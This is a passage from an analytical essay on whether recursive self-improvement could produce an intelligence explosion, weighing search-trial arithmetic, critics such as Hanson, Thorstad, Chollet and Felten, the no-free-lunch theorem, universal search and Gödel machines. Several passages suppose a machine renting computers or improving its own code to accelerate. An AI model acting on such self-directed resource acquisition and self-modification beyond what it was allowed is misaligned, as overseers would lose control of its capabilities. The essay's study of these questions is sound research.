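More speed and more copies bring different benefits, because some work has to happen in order. Yudkowsky notes that nobody could have invented the transistor before someone had discovered electricity. He calculates that a 2013 processor could carry out about 10¹⁴ sequential operations in a day. People making one remark every five seconds for 150,000 years would have made only about 10¹² remarks. An operation is much simpler than a remark, but the comparison gives an idea of how long a sequence of thoughts a computer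 could fit into a day. However, single processors had barely become faster since 2004, so he did not expect rising hardware speed to be a key factor in an explosion. More computing power now mostly means more processors working in parallel.

Even when a task can be divided, the workers have to communicate. *Superintelligence 5*, a discussion of the forms superintelligence might take, notes that adding minds generally requires more communication than speeding one up. Yudkowsky's example is a 1999 chess game in which Garry Kasparov played over the internet against a team of more than 50,000 people, about 5,000 of whom voted on a typical move. The team played far better than its strongest individual members, but Kasparov still won after 62 moves. Yudkowsky later learned that Kasparov had been reading the team's online discussion and conceded that this substantially weakens the evidence.

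Copies of a machine might work together better than the chess team did. A copy that learned a skill could pass all of it to the others, which no chess player can do. Testing designs also needs less communication than agreeing on a chess move, because each copy can test a different design and report a single score.

### How much a million trials can buy

Suppose a machine draws designs at random and keeps the best. The value of extra draws depends on how much designs differ in quality and how common the very good ones are. Outstanding designs are extremely rare if quality follows a normal distribution, but much more common if it follows a power law. The table uses a power law with an exponent of 2, in which the share of designs better than x is 1/x², so one in 100 scores above 10 and one in 10,000 scores above 100.

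| Designs tried | Bell curve: expected best, in standard deviations above average | Power law: typical best score |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.5 | 12 |
| 10,000 | 3.9 | 120 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.9 | 1,200 |

Under the power law, a hundredfold increase in trials makes the best design ten times as good. Under the bell curve, the first hundredfold increase improves the best design by 1.4 standard deviations, and the second by 1.0. A third possibility is that quality has a hard limit, perhaps set by physics. Once the best design is close to that limit, more trials barely improve it.

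A small gain in standard deviations can still make a large difference. If each standard deviation doubles a design's speed, the best of a million designs is about 30 times as fast as the average one.

With the power law, each doubling of quality takes four times as many trials as the last, so the difficulty growth, g, is always 4. If a machine ran twice as many trials per month after each doubling, each wait would still be twice as long as the one before. It would have to quadruple its trials per month to keep a steady pace. With the bell curve, one design in 44 lies more than two standard deviations above average, one in 740 more than three, and one in 32,000 more than four. If each standard deviation counts as one step, g is 17 for the step from two to three and 43 for the next, and it keeps rising. A machine that multiplied its trials per month by any fixed factor at each step would therefore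 eventually slow down.

Search can improve designs far more if it modifies the best design found so far, as evolution does, than if it draws every design from one pool. Suppose a machine spends 10,000 trials in 100 rounds of 100, with each round testing variants of the last winner. If the variants are on average as good as that winner, each round gains about 2.5 standard deviations. The total gain is then about 250 standard deviations, compared with 3.9 from a single batch of 10,000. This is also a reason to prefer speed to copies, because a machine 100 times as fast can run 100 rounds in sequence, while 100 copies working at once can only make a single round larger.

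Repeated selection is the best reason to think that searching for designs could take few resources, but random changes to a well-tuned machine usually make it worse. If the average change makes it two standard deviations worse, only one variant in 44 is an improvement, and the best of 100 variants is typically about half a standard deviation better than the original. If the machine is so finely tuned that the average change makes it four standard deviations worse, only one variant in 32,000 is an improvement. A heuristic that reduced the average harm from four standard deviations to two would make improvements about 700 times as common. How far a machine can improve without better heuristics therefore depends on how quickly good variants become rare, and we can't determine that from the fossil record or the size of the design space.

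### The price of one trial

A million trials are infeasible if each one requires training a large AI model from scratch, which can occupy thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. Those who think search could take much less compute reply that researchers can test a change on a small model first. Suppose a small test uses a thousandth of the compute of a full training run, so that a machine can test 1,000 changes with the compute for one run. If small and full-scale results both follow a bell curve and have a correlation of 0.5, the change that does best in the small tests should be about 1.6 standard deviations better than average at full scale. Testing ten changes with full runs and picking the best would give about the same gain but use ten times as much compute.

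The benefit of small tests depends on how well small models predict large ones. If the correlation is only 0.1, the winner of the 1,000 small tests should be 0.3 standard deviations above average, which is worse than the better of two full runs. Some changes might help only at large scale, and the small tests would rule them out. Others might do well only because they exploit a quirk of the small test, and a machine that selects more strictly will find more of those. But some improvements don't involve training. Testing a change to the harness around a fixed model only requires running the model on some tasks, which may take minutes.

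Physical experiments are harder to shrink. Yudkowsky says that astronomers who thought twice as fast would probably just be "twice as frustrated about telescope time". He thinks progress in pure mathematics, by contrast, depended almost entirely on how fast people could think. Most research seems to lie between these extremes. He points out that most laboratories close at night so that people can sleep, which suggests that their instruments are not the bottleneck.

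Even so, thinking would soon stop being the bottleneck for a fast machine. If a project takes nine days of thought and one day of instrument time, thinking a thousand times as fast cuts it from ten days to just over one. Any further gain has to come from faster instruments. Yudkowsky expects a rational machine to invest in them, but concedes that building them is slow compared with rewriting an algorithm.

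More trials also need more chips and electricity. Yudkowsky answers that a machine could start with existing computers, by renting them or improving its own code, and would prefer quick returns to large but slow ones. A gain of 0.1% every hour, compounded, grows to about 6,300-fold in a year, while a new chip factory might take years to return anything. But this calculation assumes that the machine finds another 0.1% every hour for 8,760 hours in a row, which no one can take for granted according to the chain argument.

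Better software can provide at least some of the extra trials. If a machine halves the computation each trial needs, the same chips can run twice as many. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argues that this kind of feedback could overcome diminishing returns once AI automates AI research. In principle, the number of trials could keep rising for a while without new hardware, provided that the savings in computation grow faster than the difficulty of finding the next ones.

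An intelligence explosion could happen even if the software loop is too weak to accelerate by itself, because the feedback could also include hardware. Forethought's *three types of intelligence explosion* describes one explosion driven by software alone, one that also needs better chip technology, and one that needs better chip production as well. The second and third kinds would allow many more trials, but new chips or factories would take time to build, however quickly the machines designed them.

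## How critics of the intelligence explosion weigh the argument

Few prominent critics of the intelligence explosion base their case on a lack of heuristics that can design ever better heuristics. The economist Robin Hanson comes closest, because he doubts that very general methods of improvement exist. Some other critics accept that methods keep improving but argue that progress stays slow anyway, and others point to limits that no method could remove. If a machine could keep designing better heuristics, much of Hanson's objection would be met, but several of the other objections would remain almost as strong.

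### Minds as cities

Hanson has disputed the idea since at least late 2008, when he and Yudkowsky debated online whether AIs with general intelligence could improve their own capabilities. Two of his later blog posts are relevant to heuristics, and Muehlhauser quotes both in *Criticisms of intelligence explosion*, a list of objections with short replies. In *Is the City-ularity Near?*, Hanson compares a mind to a city, arguing that the parts of each depend on one another in so many ways that nobody knows enough to redesign the whole, so both improve best gradually. A "super mind theory" could bring vast gains at once, but he says none exists. In *The Betterness Explosion*, he adds that theories of how to improve something usually cover a narrow range of abilities, and that "very general and useful theories are quite rare".

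As an exception, he allows that removing an artificial restriction can improve many abilities at once, as when re-enabling a computer's disabled memory makes every program run better. Another critic on Muehlhauser's list, who writes as rwallace, thinks human evolution worked this way. On this account, an ape could leap to human intelligence because its brain was already highly developed and lacked only symbolic thought, whereas computers have always handled symbols well. Muehlhauser replied that computing had a different gap, since computing power was accumulating before anyone understood the algorithms behind general intelligence.

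A very general theory of improvement would be a single meta-heuristic that worked on everything. If Hanson is right that no such theory exists, heuristics could still design better heuristics, but the chain would have to consist of many narrow ones, each suited to one part of the machine. Muehlhauser accepts this in his main reply. He says an explosion doesn't need a breakthrough that improves every ability at once, because an AI could use its speed, its copies and their shared goals to improve itself in dozens or thousands of ways fairly quickly.

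Muehlhauser's argument is stronger if the improvements multiply. A thousand gains of 1% each make a machine about 21,000 times as able if they compound, but only 11 times as able if they add up. Hanson's comparison gives a reason to expect less than full compounding, because a change that helps one part of a city can harm another, as when a wider road into the centre fills all the car parks. Muehlhauser also gives no reason why the thousandth improvement should be as easy to find as the tenth. He is right that an explosion could do without a general theory, but it would still need a continuing supply of narrow improvements.

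### How fast research gets harder

Thorstad thinks good ideas become harder to find as research continues. He compares research to fishing in a deep pond without restocking it. People catch the easiest fish first, and the rest are warier and live deeper, so each catch takes longer.

He supports this with figures from several fields. A billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than 40 US-approved drugs in the 1950s but fewer than one in the 2000s. Some of that fall might reflect stricter trials rather than scarcer ideas. In farming, developed countries raised research spending by over 60% between 1971 and 1991, while growth in crop yields per acre fell by 15%.

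The figure closest to AI concerns Moore's law, the doubling of hardware capacity about every two years. Thorstad cites the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, who found that the productivity of semiconductor research fell eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014. Capacity kept doubling only because the industry put vastly more labour and capital into research.

This gives a rough value for difficulty growth, g, which the chain argument doesn't provide. Capacity doubled about 21 times over those 43 years. If the work per doubling rose eighteenfold, each doubling took about 14% more work than the last, so g was about 1.14. At that rate, a machine with a fixed heuristic would need about 20 units of time for ten steps, compared with 1,023 when g is 2. The machine would accelerate if each step let it search more than about 15% faster.

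However, the number of transistors in a machine is not the same as its intelligence. If a machine needed 100 times as many transistors to become twice as able, each doubling of ability would take six or seven doublings of the transistor count, and g would be about 2.4. Thorstad is right that even a small fall in productivity becomes large when it compounds over many rounds.

The same record shows that growth can continue at a steady pace while research gets harder. Research effort grew about as fast as the difficulty, so in the model search growth, h, was about equal to g. Thorstad considers this unsustainable, and says most forecasters think Moore's law will end this decade or has already ended. But people and their money supplied the extra effort, whereas in an intelligence explosion the machines would supply much of it.

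Thorstad anticipates this reply. He grants that machines would cope better than people with the growing stock of knowledge a researcher has to master, but he says that fishing-out is a feature of problems, not of the agents who work on them. That describes g well, but whether the waits get longer also depends on h, which varies with how many agents there are, how fast they think and how good their methods are. Total output can rise every year even while each researcher finds less. The figures support the claim that improvements get harder to find, which the chain argument also requires, but they don't show that machines would fail to keep up.

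Thorstad is more persuasive when he criticizes others' reasons for thinking that machines would keep up as good ideas become harder to find. Chalmers supports his proportionality thesis by comparing Alan Turing with an average person. He says a fairly small difference in their ability to design things meant that Turing designed a computer and the average person designed nothing important. Thorstad objects that this is a single observation from the earliest days of computing, when good ideas were still easy to find. He adds that many of Turing's contemporaries were more intelligent than Turing but much less able to design a computer.

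The philosopher Nick Bostrom made a more detailed case in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. In his model, intelligence grows at a rate equal to the design effort put into a system divided by its recalcitrance, the effort needed for one unit of improvement. In one scenario, he assumes that roughly constant effort has doubled the capacity of systems every 18 months, which is possible only if recalcitrance falls as systems improve. Once a machine adds its own growing effort, its intelligence doubles in 7.5 months and becomes infinite at 18 months. Thorstad answers with Bloom's figures, which show that the historical effort was far from constant. If recalcitrance rose instead, Bostrom's model would not give even exponential growth under the same assumptions. This reply removes Bostrom's evidence for falling recalcitrance, but it leaves open what would happen if machines supplied effort much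 faster than people have.

### Chess ratings and the choice of unit

Even if hardware keeps improving, each improvement may add less intelligence than the last. Thorstad notes that the number of transistors in the best circuits rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022. If intelligence had risen in proportion, computers would have become about 33 million times as intelligent, which he expects many readers to find implausible. He also relies on a survey by Thompson and colleagues, who found that exponential increases in computing power produced linear gains in performance in chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and the modelling of underground oil reservoirs.

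The computer scientist Edward Felten made a similar argument from chess in a 2018 blog post for CITP, a centre for technology policy at Princeton University. The ratings of chess programs rose almost linearly for more than 30 years, although computing capacity and the performance of chess algorithms both grew exponentially. The progress in algorithms matters for the chain argument because it shows that people kept finding better methods for three decades. Felten therefore grants something like an exponential series of heuristics in chess, but thinks that it produced only linear gains.

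Felten then asks what would happen if designing machines were like playing chess. If a machine's intelligence grew at a rate proportional to its own logarithm, by time T it would have grown roughly like T × log T, barely faster than linear. Felten finds such diminishing returns very plausible based on his knowledge of computational complexity theory, which studies how much closer extra computing can get you to a goal. But he accepts that nobody knows for sure.

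But a steady rise in a program's Elo rating isn't itself a sign of diminishing returns, because the scale is logarithmic. Leads of 100, 200 and 400 points give a player odds of winning of about 1.8 to 1, 3.2 to 1 and 10 to 1. If a program gains 50 points a year for 30 years, its odds of beating its original version grow by a third every year and end above 5,000 to 1.

The choice of unit matters once ability feeds back into growth. Suppose each doubling of computing power adds 100 points to a machine's rating as a designer, and the machine uses its designs to get more computing power. If it adds computing power at a rate proportional to its points, growth follows Felten's formula and is nearly linear. If the rate is proportional to its odds, each doubling of computing power multiplies the rate by 1.8, and computing power grows as roughly the sixth power of time. We can't tell from the chess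 record which assumption is closer to the truth, because a chess program's rating has no effect on how soon the next program arrives.

Some other scales are harder to dismiss as arbitrary. People plan by the day, so extending a reliable forecast by a day adds about one day of value, however much computing it takes. If each extra day takes several times as much computing, the returns diminish for anyone who uses forecasts. For self-improvement, the relevant measure is the time until the next machine, and none of the five fields in Thompson's survey measures that. Thorstad invites his opponents to supply a measure of intelligence that consistently grows exponentially. The odds of winning at chess do, but they help his opponents only if someone can connect them to how fast machines can be designed.

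### Chollet's self-improving civilisation

François Chollet, who created the programming library Keras, argued in a 2017 essay, *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*, that recursive self-improvement is already under way and doesn't explode. In his view, our ability to solve problems lies mostly in civilisation's tools and knowledge, which civilisation uses to make better ones. Yet he says that physics made about as much progress between 1950 and 2000 as between 1900 and 1950, that mathematics is not advancing significantly faster than in 1920, and that medicine has improved linearly on essentially all its measures for decades. He blames bottlenecks, longer training, narrower specialisms and the difficulty of coordinating many parts.

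Chollet's argument holds even if heuristics can design ever better heuristics. He says methods of discovery have kept improving while progress has stayed linear. On his account, a machine that invented its own heuristics would be one more such improvement.

Yudkowsky answered Chollet point by point in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2017). Chollet had claimed that no complex real-world system keeps multiplying by a constant factor. Yudkowsky points to world GDP, which has kept growing exponentially because people find ways around shortages. That refutes the general claim, but the world economy takes decades to double, so it is a poor model for a machine that improves in months.

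Yudkowsky broadly agrees that recent scientific progress has looked linear. He blames human bureaucracy, which he wouldn't expect to hold back a single unified agent, and he notes that people have to learn everything from scratch while machines could copy what they know. He offers no measurements to support the bureaucracy explanation, and harder problems would produce the same slowdown. Chollet's evidence is also loose, because there is no agreed unit for comparing progress in physics from one half-century to another.

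Yudkowsky also guesses how much bottlenecks would limit progress. If AI researchers thought 1,000 times as fast, with access to computers but no new experiments in physics or biology, he thinks progress might speed up only 50-fold. Giving today's researchers processors 1,000 times as fast, he guesses, might speed it up at most fivefold. Even with such severe bottlenecks, a 50-fold speed-up would fit half a century of AI research into a year. But a single speed-up would not make progress keep accelerating.

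One of Chollet's arguments would rule out a chain of ever more general heuristics. Under the "no free lunch" theorem, no method of solving problems beats chance across all possible problems, and Chollet concludes from this that general intelligence doesn't exist. Yudkowsky replies that the problems we actually meet are full of patterns. Laplace's rule of succession, for example, predicts a coin's next flip from its past flips. After M heads and N tails, it gives heads a probability of (M + 1)/(M + N + 2), which is about two-thirds after 150 heads and 75 tails. The rule can learn the bias of any coin, but it misses a repeating sequence such as heads, tails, tails. A person does no better than the rule on a fair coin, but notices the repeating sequence and soon predicts every flip.

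Yudkowsky is right that methods can become more general without contradicting the theorem. *We're Not Platonists, We've Just Learned The Bitter Lesson* (2023), an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, also argues that the case for an explosion needs intelligence to exist only in the fuzzy way that all concepts do. But ranking methods by generality doesn't show that each one helps design the next, because Laplace's rule does not help anyone find the more general method that follows it.

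Yudkowsky's favourite counterexample is AlphaGo Zero, a program that taught itself Go in three days, without human games, and surpassed everything people had learned about the game. He sees no strong reason why a more general system couldn't do the same for scientific reasoning. But Go has exact rules and a clear winner, so trials take little computation, and people designed the program's learning method. The example is therefore better evidence for searching with many trials than for heuristics that design ever better heuristics.

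### Limits that remain with perfect heuristics

Some objections would still apply even if machines kept finding better heuristics. Thorstad notes that if a tenth of an algorithm's work can't be sped up, the algorithm can become at most ten times as fast, much as a machine that thinks quickly must still wait for its instruments. Mines, chip factories and power stations also take time to build. Transistors are already only about ten times as wide as a typical atom, which leaves engineers little room to shrink them further.

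Jeff Hawkins, a critic on Muehlhauser's list, similarly says that computers which design computers might accelerate progress for a while but would eventually hit limits of size and speed. Muehlhauser answers that physical limits easily allow enough intelligence to transform the solar system. The two claims are compatible, because distant limits allow for an explosion but don't determine how long the machines would take to reach those limits.

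*Don't Fear the Reaper* (Benthall, 2015) starts from Bostrom's model, in which intelligence grows at a rate equal to effort divided by recalcitrance, the difficulty of making further improvements. If effort rises in proportion to intelligence and recalcitrance stays constant, growth is exponential. If recalcitrance also rises in proportion to intelligence, the two cancel and growth becomes linear. Benthall thinks this could happen once a machine has found the easy improvements and must search longer for the rest. He admits that the argument isn't decisive, and the result depends on his choice of rate. If recalcitrance rose only with the square root of intelligence, growth would be quadratic.

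Benthall's main argument concerns prediction, which he considers a part of intelligence in every field. A predictor gives each hypothesis a starting probability, its prior, and updates it as data arrive. It could improve by calculating the updates more accurately or faster, starting from a better prior, or getting better data. But the calculations can't be better than exact, and the hardware limits their speed. Benthall also holds that a machine has no intelligent way to improve its prior, because the prior is by definition whatever it hasn't learned from data. That leaves hardware and data, and a machine must get both from the outside world.

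All of these limits exist, but a machine could start far below them. Exact updates take too much computation for most realistic sets of hypotheses, so real predictors use approximations, which better heuristics could improve. The person who notices that a sequence of coin flips repeats makes better predictions from the same flips than Laplace's rule does. AlphaGo Zero produced its own data by playing against itself, and a machine can do something similar in mathematics or programming. Benthall's argument is strongest in fields where new data come from slow physical experiments.

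In *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, Luuk (2026) tries to calculate how much intelligence can speed up such experiments. In the model, a researcher chooses hypotheses to test from a pool in which a share r would lead to progress. Intelligence is a number β between 0 and 1. The researcher picks the best available hypothesis with probability β and otherwise picks at random, so the chance that a test succeeds is β + (1 − β)r.

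If one hypothesis in 100 is productive, a researcher with a β of 0.1 succeeds in about 11% of tests and needs about nine tests per success. A perfect chooser, with a β of 1, needs one. However rare productive hypotheses become, the perfect chooser succeeds at most ten times as often, because its advantage can't exceed the ratio of the two β values. Luuk also ran simulations in which a physical test took 100 times as long as a digital one. The perfect chooser needed 902 units of time to make every available discovery in the physical setting and 9.4 in the digital one, although the settings also differed somewhat in other ways.

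In Luuk's model, any chain of better heuristics must end, because once β reaches 1 no heuristic can choose better and only faster tests can help. But this conclusion depends on his assumption that intelligence only improves the choice of hypotheses from a given pool. A real researcher who became more able might also devise a quicker test or think of a hypothesis that wasn't in the pool. Luuk accepts that testing is a much weaker bottleneck in purely digital work. This exception is important for AI research, although large training runs can still make digital tests slow.

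The critics therefore stand to lose different amounts if a chain of better heuristics exists.

| Critic | Main premise | Does the objection need the chain to be missing? |
|---|---|---|
| Hanson | Very general theories of improvement are rare | Partly. Many narrow heuristics could still form a chain |
| Thorstad | Ideas get harder to find, and bottlenecks and physical limits slow growth | Partly. A chain could offset harder ideas but not fixed limits |
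| Felten | Exponential inputs may bring only linear gains | No. Chess algorithms did keep improving |
| Chollet | Civilisation already improves itself, and progress is linear | No. He grants that methods improve |
| Benthall | Prediction depends on data and hardware | Mostly no, though rising search costs are part of his case |
| Luuk | Every test takes time, however well a machine chooses it | No. Even a perfect chooser has to wait |

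### The burden of proof and the record so far

Thorstad and Felten put the burden of proof on those who predict an explosion, as Kruel did in 2011. Thorstad gives the cautionary example of world population, which rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975. A well-known model from 1960 extended the trend to an infinite population by 2026, but demographers now expect the population to level off at around 11 billion by 2100. Thorstad argues that anyone who predicts sustained acceleration must explain why it would continue while intelligence grows by many orders of magnitude.

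It is fair to demand strong evidence for fast growth, but weak evidence doesn't show that growth will be slow. Thorstad draws that conclusion by treating the intelligence explosion hypothesis as implausible from the outset, and people who start with a different estimate can accept most of his criticisms without sharing his confidence. He also allows that falling productivity may not severely threaten research that goes only "a hop, skip or a jump" beyond present knowledge. A hundredfold gain over 30 years, which would satisfy Chalmers, might need less acceleration than the growth Thorstad disputes.

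El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, claims that the evidence so far counts against an intelligence explosion. As of November 2025, he writes, no system had shown sustained, open-ended and autonomous self-improvement. Experiments produced modest gains for one or two cycles and then levelled off. Even in programs that evolve their own solutions, he says, people defined which options were possible, how they were scored and how they could be changed.

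Part of this criticism is already out of date. In the 2026 paper *Hyperagents*, the meta agent can modify itself, so people no longer fix every way of making changes. The broader claim is harder to refute, because a program that can rewrite its own improver may still run out of useful changes after a few rounds. A counterexample would be a program that keeps improving over many rounds, with little human help, and gets better at finding improvements as it goes.

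El Louadi also points to rising costs. He reports that annual spending on AI research and development grew from $52 billion in 2020 to a projected $250 billion in 2025, while the yearly gain on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025. But scores can't exceed 100%, so gains must shrink as models approach the top. Rising 16.1 points from 50% and rising 3.6 points from 89% both cut a model's mistakes by about a third.

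He also argues that if machines were starting to automate their own progress, each improvement should take less effort than the last. That doesn't follow, because in the model with a g of 2 and an h of 4, the work doubles at every step and the waits still halve. His spending figures do suggest that outside money paid for much of the growth in AI research up to 2025. Increasingly long waits between comparable improvements, even as machines took over more of the research, would be stronger evidence against an explosion.

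## Whether a heuristic for designing heuristics must exist

People who disagree about whether a chain of better heuristics exists may be arguing about different things. There are at least four separate claims:

1. Some procedure designs better heuristics.
2. Some procedure improves itself.
3. The chain of better heuristics has no end.
4. At each stage, the machine can find the next heuristic by itself, and the gains keep up with the rising difficulty.

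Some procedure for designing better heuristics exists, because human researchers already do this. They have found better and better ways to plan a van's route, for example, and if the brain is a machine, as Chalmers argues, another machine could in principle follow the same procedure. That doesn't show that the procedure can improve itself. Yampolskiy's program improves itself by speeding up its own code, but it runs out of useful changes after a few passes. Even an endless chain of better heuristics might be too weak to matter, for example if each were 1% better than the last but took twice as much work to find.

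An explosion requires the machine to find each link in time. In the model, search growth (h) must at least equal difficulty growth (g), and the machine accelerates only if h exceeds g. The chain can be finite, since 49 successive increases of 10% are enough for Chalmers's hundredfold increase. Mathematicians have proved results relevant to all four claims, but most concern what exists or what a machine could do with unlimited time.

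### No free lunch

The no-free-lunch theorem for search, which David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997, seems to rule out a general heuristic. It states that if every possible problem is equally likely, all search methods perform equally well on average. Chollet used a version of it to argue against the idea of general intelligence.

The smallest interesting case has two designs and two levels of quality. Suppose a dispatcher can try two routes, A and B, and each is either good or bad, which makes four possible problems. One heuristic is to try A first, and another is to try B first.

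| Route A | Route B | Trials needed if A comes first | Trials needed if B comes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Good | 1 | 1 |
| Good | Bad | 1 | 2 |
| Bad | Good | 2 | 1 |
| Bad | Bad | No good route | No good route |

If all four problems are equally likely, each heuristic finds a good route on the first trial half the time, needs a second trial a quarter of the time, and fails a quarter of the time. Learning that A is bad doesn't help, because B is still as likely to be good as bad. The same holds with more routes and levels of quality. The routes already tried give no information about the others, so no rule for choosing the next one is better than any other.

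The theorem also covers the choice between heuristics. The dispatcher's rule-finder tries each rule on a fresh month of deliveries and keeps the one that does best. *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (Wolpert, 2020) compares this method, called cross-validation, with its opposite, which keeps whichever candidate did worst in the test. Averaged over all possible problems, the two do equally well on new cases. Logic alone therefore doesn't justify preferring cross-validation, though hardly any scientist would choose the opposite. So no meta-heuristic can work whatever the world is like.

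The usual reply is that real problems don't come from a uniform distribution. Suppose route B is a newer road and is never worse than A. That excludes the problem in which A is good and B is bad. If the other three are equally likely, trying B first succeeds immediately in two cases out of three, and trying A first in only one, so knowing one fact about the roads is enough to produce a useful heuristic. *When and Why Metaheuristics Researchers Can Ignore "No Free Lunch" Theorems* (2019) likewise objects that the set of all possible problems is enormous and includes many that would never arise in practice. It cites the AI researcher Marcus Hutter, who calls the theorem a "myth" with little practical importance, because people rarely want to search through white noise.

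The two heuristics still tie under some restrictions, such as when the dispatcher knows only that at least one of the routes is good. According to Igel and Toussaint's *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, all methods tie on a set of equally likely problems exactly when the set is closed under permutation, meaning that relabelling the routes always turns one problem in the set into another that is also in it. Such sets quickly become rare as the number of routes grows. With two routes, each good or bad, 7 of the 15 possible sets of problems are closed under permutation. With ten routes, only 2,047 of about 10³⁰⁸ are. Igel and Toussaint also think the problems people care about are unlikely to form such a set.

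Wolpert agrees that the uniform distribution is a mathematical tool and not a description of the world. But he warns that knowing the distribution isn't uniform isn't enough to choose a method. If the dispatcher knows that one road is never worse than the other, but not which one, he still has no reason to try either first. A search does well to the extent that it fits the problems it is used on. Wolpert suggests that thousands of person-years of research on the travelling-salesman problem have achieved such a fit.

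The theorem is therefore weak evidence against a chain of better heuristics. It does imply that a machine can't build the chain without information about its problems. Its designers might supply this information, or the machine might gather it from its own trials. The information may go out of date, because a heuristic that fits the machine's present design might not fit the next one. Lenat made a similar argument about changing fields. The resources that trials use therefore still matter, even for a machine with excellent heuristics.

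### Universal search and its constant factor

In 1973 the computer scientist Leonid Levin described a search that needs almost no information about the problem beyond a quick way to check an answer. It tries all possible programs and gives the shorter ones more time. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) uses a version that works in rounds, each twice as long as the last. A 3-bit program gets an eighth of each round, and a 10-bit program gets about a thousandth.

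Suppose a 3-bit program solves the problem in 1,000 steps. Universal search first gives it enough time in the round of 8,192 steps. All the rounds through that one take about 16,400 steps in total, about 16 times as many as the program needs alone. For a 3-bit program this factor never exceeds 32, however large the problem becomes.

Computer scientists call a method like this optimal up to a constant factor. For problems whose answers are quick to check, no heuristic can beat it by more than a fixed factor as the problems grow. A machine might still need a chain of heuristics, because that factor can be enormous. It doubles with every bit of the heuristic's program. For a program of 100 bits, about as much information as 12 letters of ordinary text, it is at least 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰. If that program would solve the problem in a microsecond, universal search would take about 40 quadrillion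 years. Schmidhuber says the factor is typically far greater than 10¹⁰⁰⁰.

The chain argument is about the size of this constant. A heuristic that supplied 40 of the 100 bits in advance would make the search about a trillion times as fast. A factor of about 10¹⁸ would remain, so the machine would need further heuristics, and each could make the next easier to find.

Schmidhuber's Optimal Ordered Problem Solver is meant to build such a series. It stores the programs that solved earlier problems and spends half its time on programs that begin with the most recent one. It spends the other half on new programs, which can also reuse stored ones. A program can change the probabilities that guide the rest of the search, so the solver also searches for better ways of searching. If the old solutions are useless for the next problem, they slow the search by at most a factor of about eight. There is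 no matching guarantee of a gain, because whether the old solutions help depends on how much successive problems have in common.

### One method in place of many levels

A meta-heuristic seems to lead to an infinite regress. For example, one program might plan routes, a second find rules for the first, a third improve the rule-finder, and a fourth improve the third. If every level needed its own program, a self-improving machine would need infinitely many programs or have to stop at a level that nothing could improve.

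A machine can avoid this if its improver accepts any program as input, including its own code. The dispatcher's rule-finder could propose a change to a rule, test it and keep it if deliveries improve. It could then propose a change to its own code and judge it by the same standard, so no third program is needed to improve the rule-finder. Lenat's advice to split up whichever part uses the most resources could also be applied to itself.

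This only works if the machine counts the later effects of a change. Suppose a change to the rule-finder takes ten hours to make and doesn't shorten any route directly, but lets the machine find each new rule an hour sooner. The change is a waste if it's judged by tomorrow's deliveries, but it saves 90 hours overall if the machine goes on to find 100 more rules. A score that covers the machine's whole future also includes any benefit to later changes in the rule-finder, and so on through all the levels.

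The Gödel machine is an exact version of this idea. It starts with an ordinary problem solver, a program that searches for proofs, and a set of axioms. The axioms describe its hardware, its code, the known properties of its environment, and the quantity to maximise, such as expected total reward over its lifetime. The proof searcher generates possible rewrites of the machine's code together with proofs about them. The machine carries out a rewrite only after proving that doing so now gives a higher expected reward than leaving the code alone. The rewrite can change any part of the code, including the proof searcher.

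If the machine leaves its code alone, it continues to search for better rewrites. A proof that a rewrite is worth making therefore also proves that it is better than waiting, so Schmidhuber calls the rewrites globally optimal, relative to the machine's axioms and its initial method of searching for proofs. The same proof also accounts for how the rewrite will affect every later one, which is why he writes that all the possible "meta-levels" of the system "are collapsed into one".

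The Gödel machine is a counterexample to the version of the chain argument that requires a separate heuristic at every level, but this doesn't show that the machine would find useful rewrites soon enough. Some true statements about the machine can't be proved from its axioms, and it must ignore any improvement whose value it can't prove. It also can't benefit from a proof that takes too long to find. Its initial proof searcher is a form of universal search, so if it takes 100 bits to specify a program that writes the necessary proof, the search again multiplies the running time by about 10³⁰. Schmidhuber points out that the machine can reduce this slowdown by rewriting its proof searcher, but the original searcher has to find the first such rewrite.

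Schmidhuber is not worried about improvements that have no proof, because he thinks people couldn't do much with them either. That seems wrong, since programmers constantly adopt changes that did well in tests without proof. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, report that practical self-improving systems no longer require proof and rely on statistical estimates or tests. This makes improvements much easier to accept, but removes the guarantee that a change helps in the long run.

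A machine that improves itself perfectly by its own standard might also stop becoming more capable. Schmidhuber imagines an environment in which the most rewarding policy is to repeat one simple action forever, as quickly as possible. The best rewrite there might delete most of the machine's software, including its proof searcher. In another environment, a machine with a 100-year lifetime might spend ten years building faster hardware. The proof guarantees progress towards the machine's goal, but whether that progress requires more intelligence depends on the goal and the environment.

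### Self-reference as a threshold

In July 2026, Zhang and colleagues proposed that sustained self-improvement depends on crossing a single threshold. They start from the mathematician John von Neumann's observation that a machine must exceed a critical level of complexity to build others at least as complex as itself, and that machines below this level can build only simpler ones. His design for a self-reproducing machine included a description of the whole machine, which the machine would follow to build its offspring and copy for them to use.

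Zhang and colleagues argue that the equivalent for self-improving AI is introspection, which they define as a system's capacity to simulate and evaluate its own operation. This definition doesn't require consciousness.

Their construction uses a theorem by the logician Stephen Kleene. He proved that for any procedure that always finishes and turns one program into another, some program behaves exactly like the version of itself that the procedure would produce. In practice, a programmer can write a program as if it had access to its own complete source code. Zhang and colleagues choose a procedure that simulates a program for a limited number of steps, scores the result and modifies the code based on the score. By Kleene's theorem, some program applies this procedure to itself and outputs a successor, which can do the same.

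Once the first such program exists, its successors inherit the ability as long as the changes leave the central machinery intact. The program can also replace that machinery safely by storing the new version as inactive data, passing control to it and then overwriting the old version. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the threshold is "crossed exactly once". If so, a machine needs no further breakthrough in self-reference to keep modifying itself.

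However, better modifications are harder to find than self-reference is to achieve. Zhang and colleagues prove that their program can reach any possible source code in a finite number of changes, but that number can be hopelessly large. One of their constructions tries every possible addition to the program in order of length, so it would reach a particular 100-bit addition only after trying about 10³⁰ others. This blind search takes as much computation as universal search.

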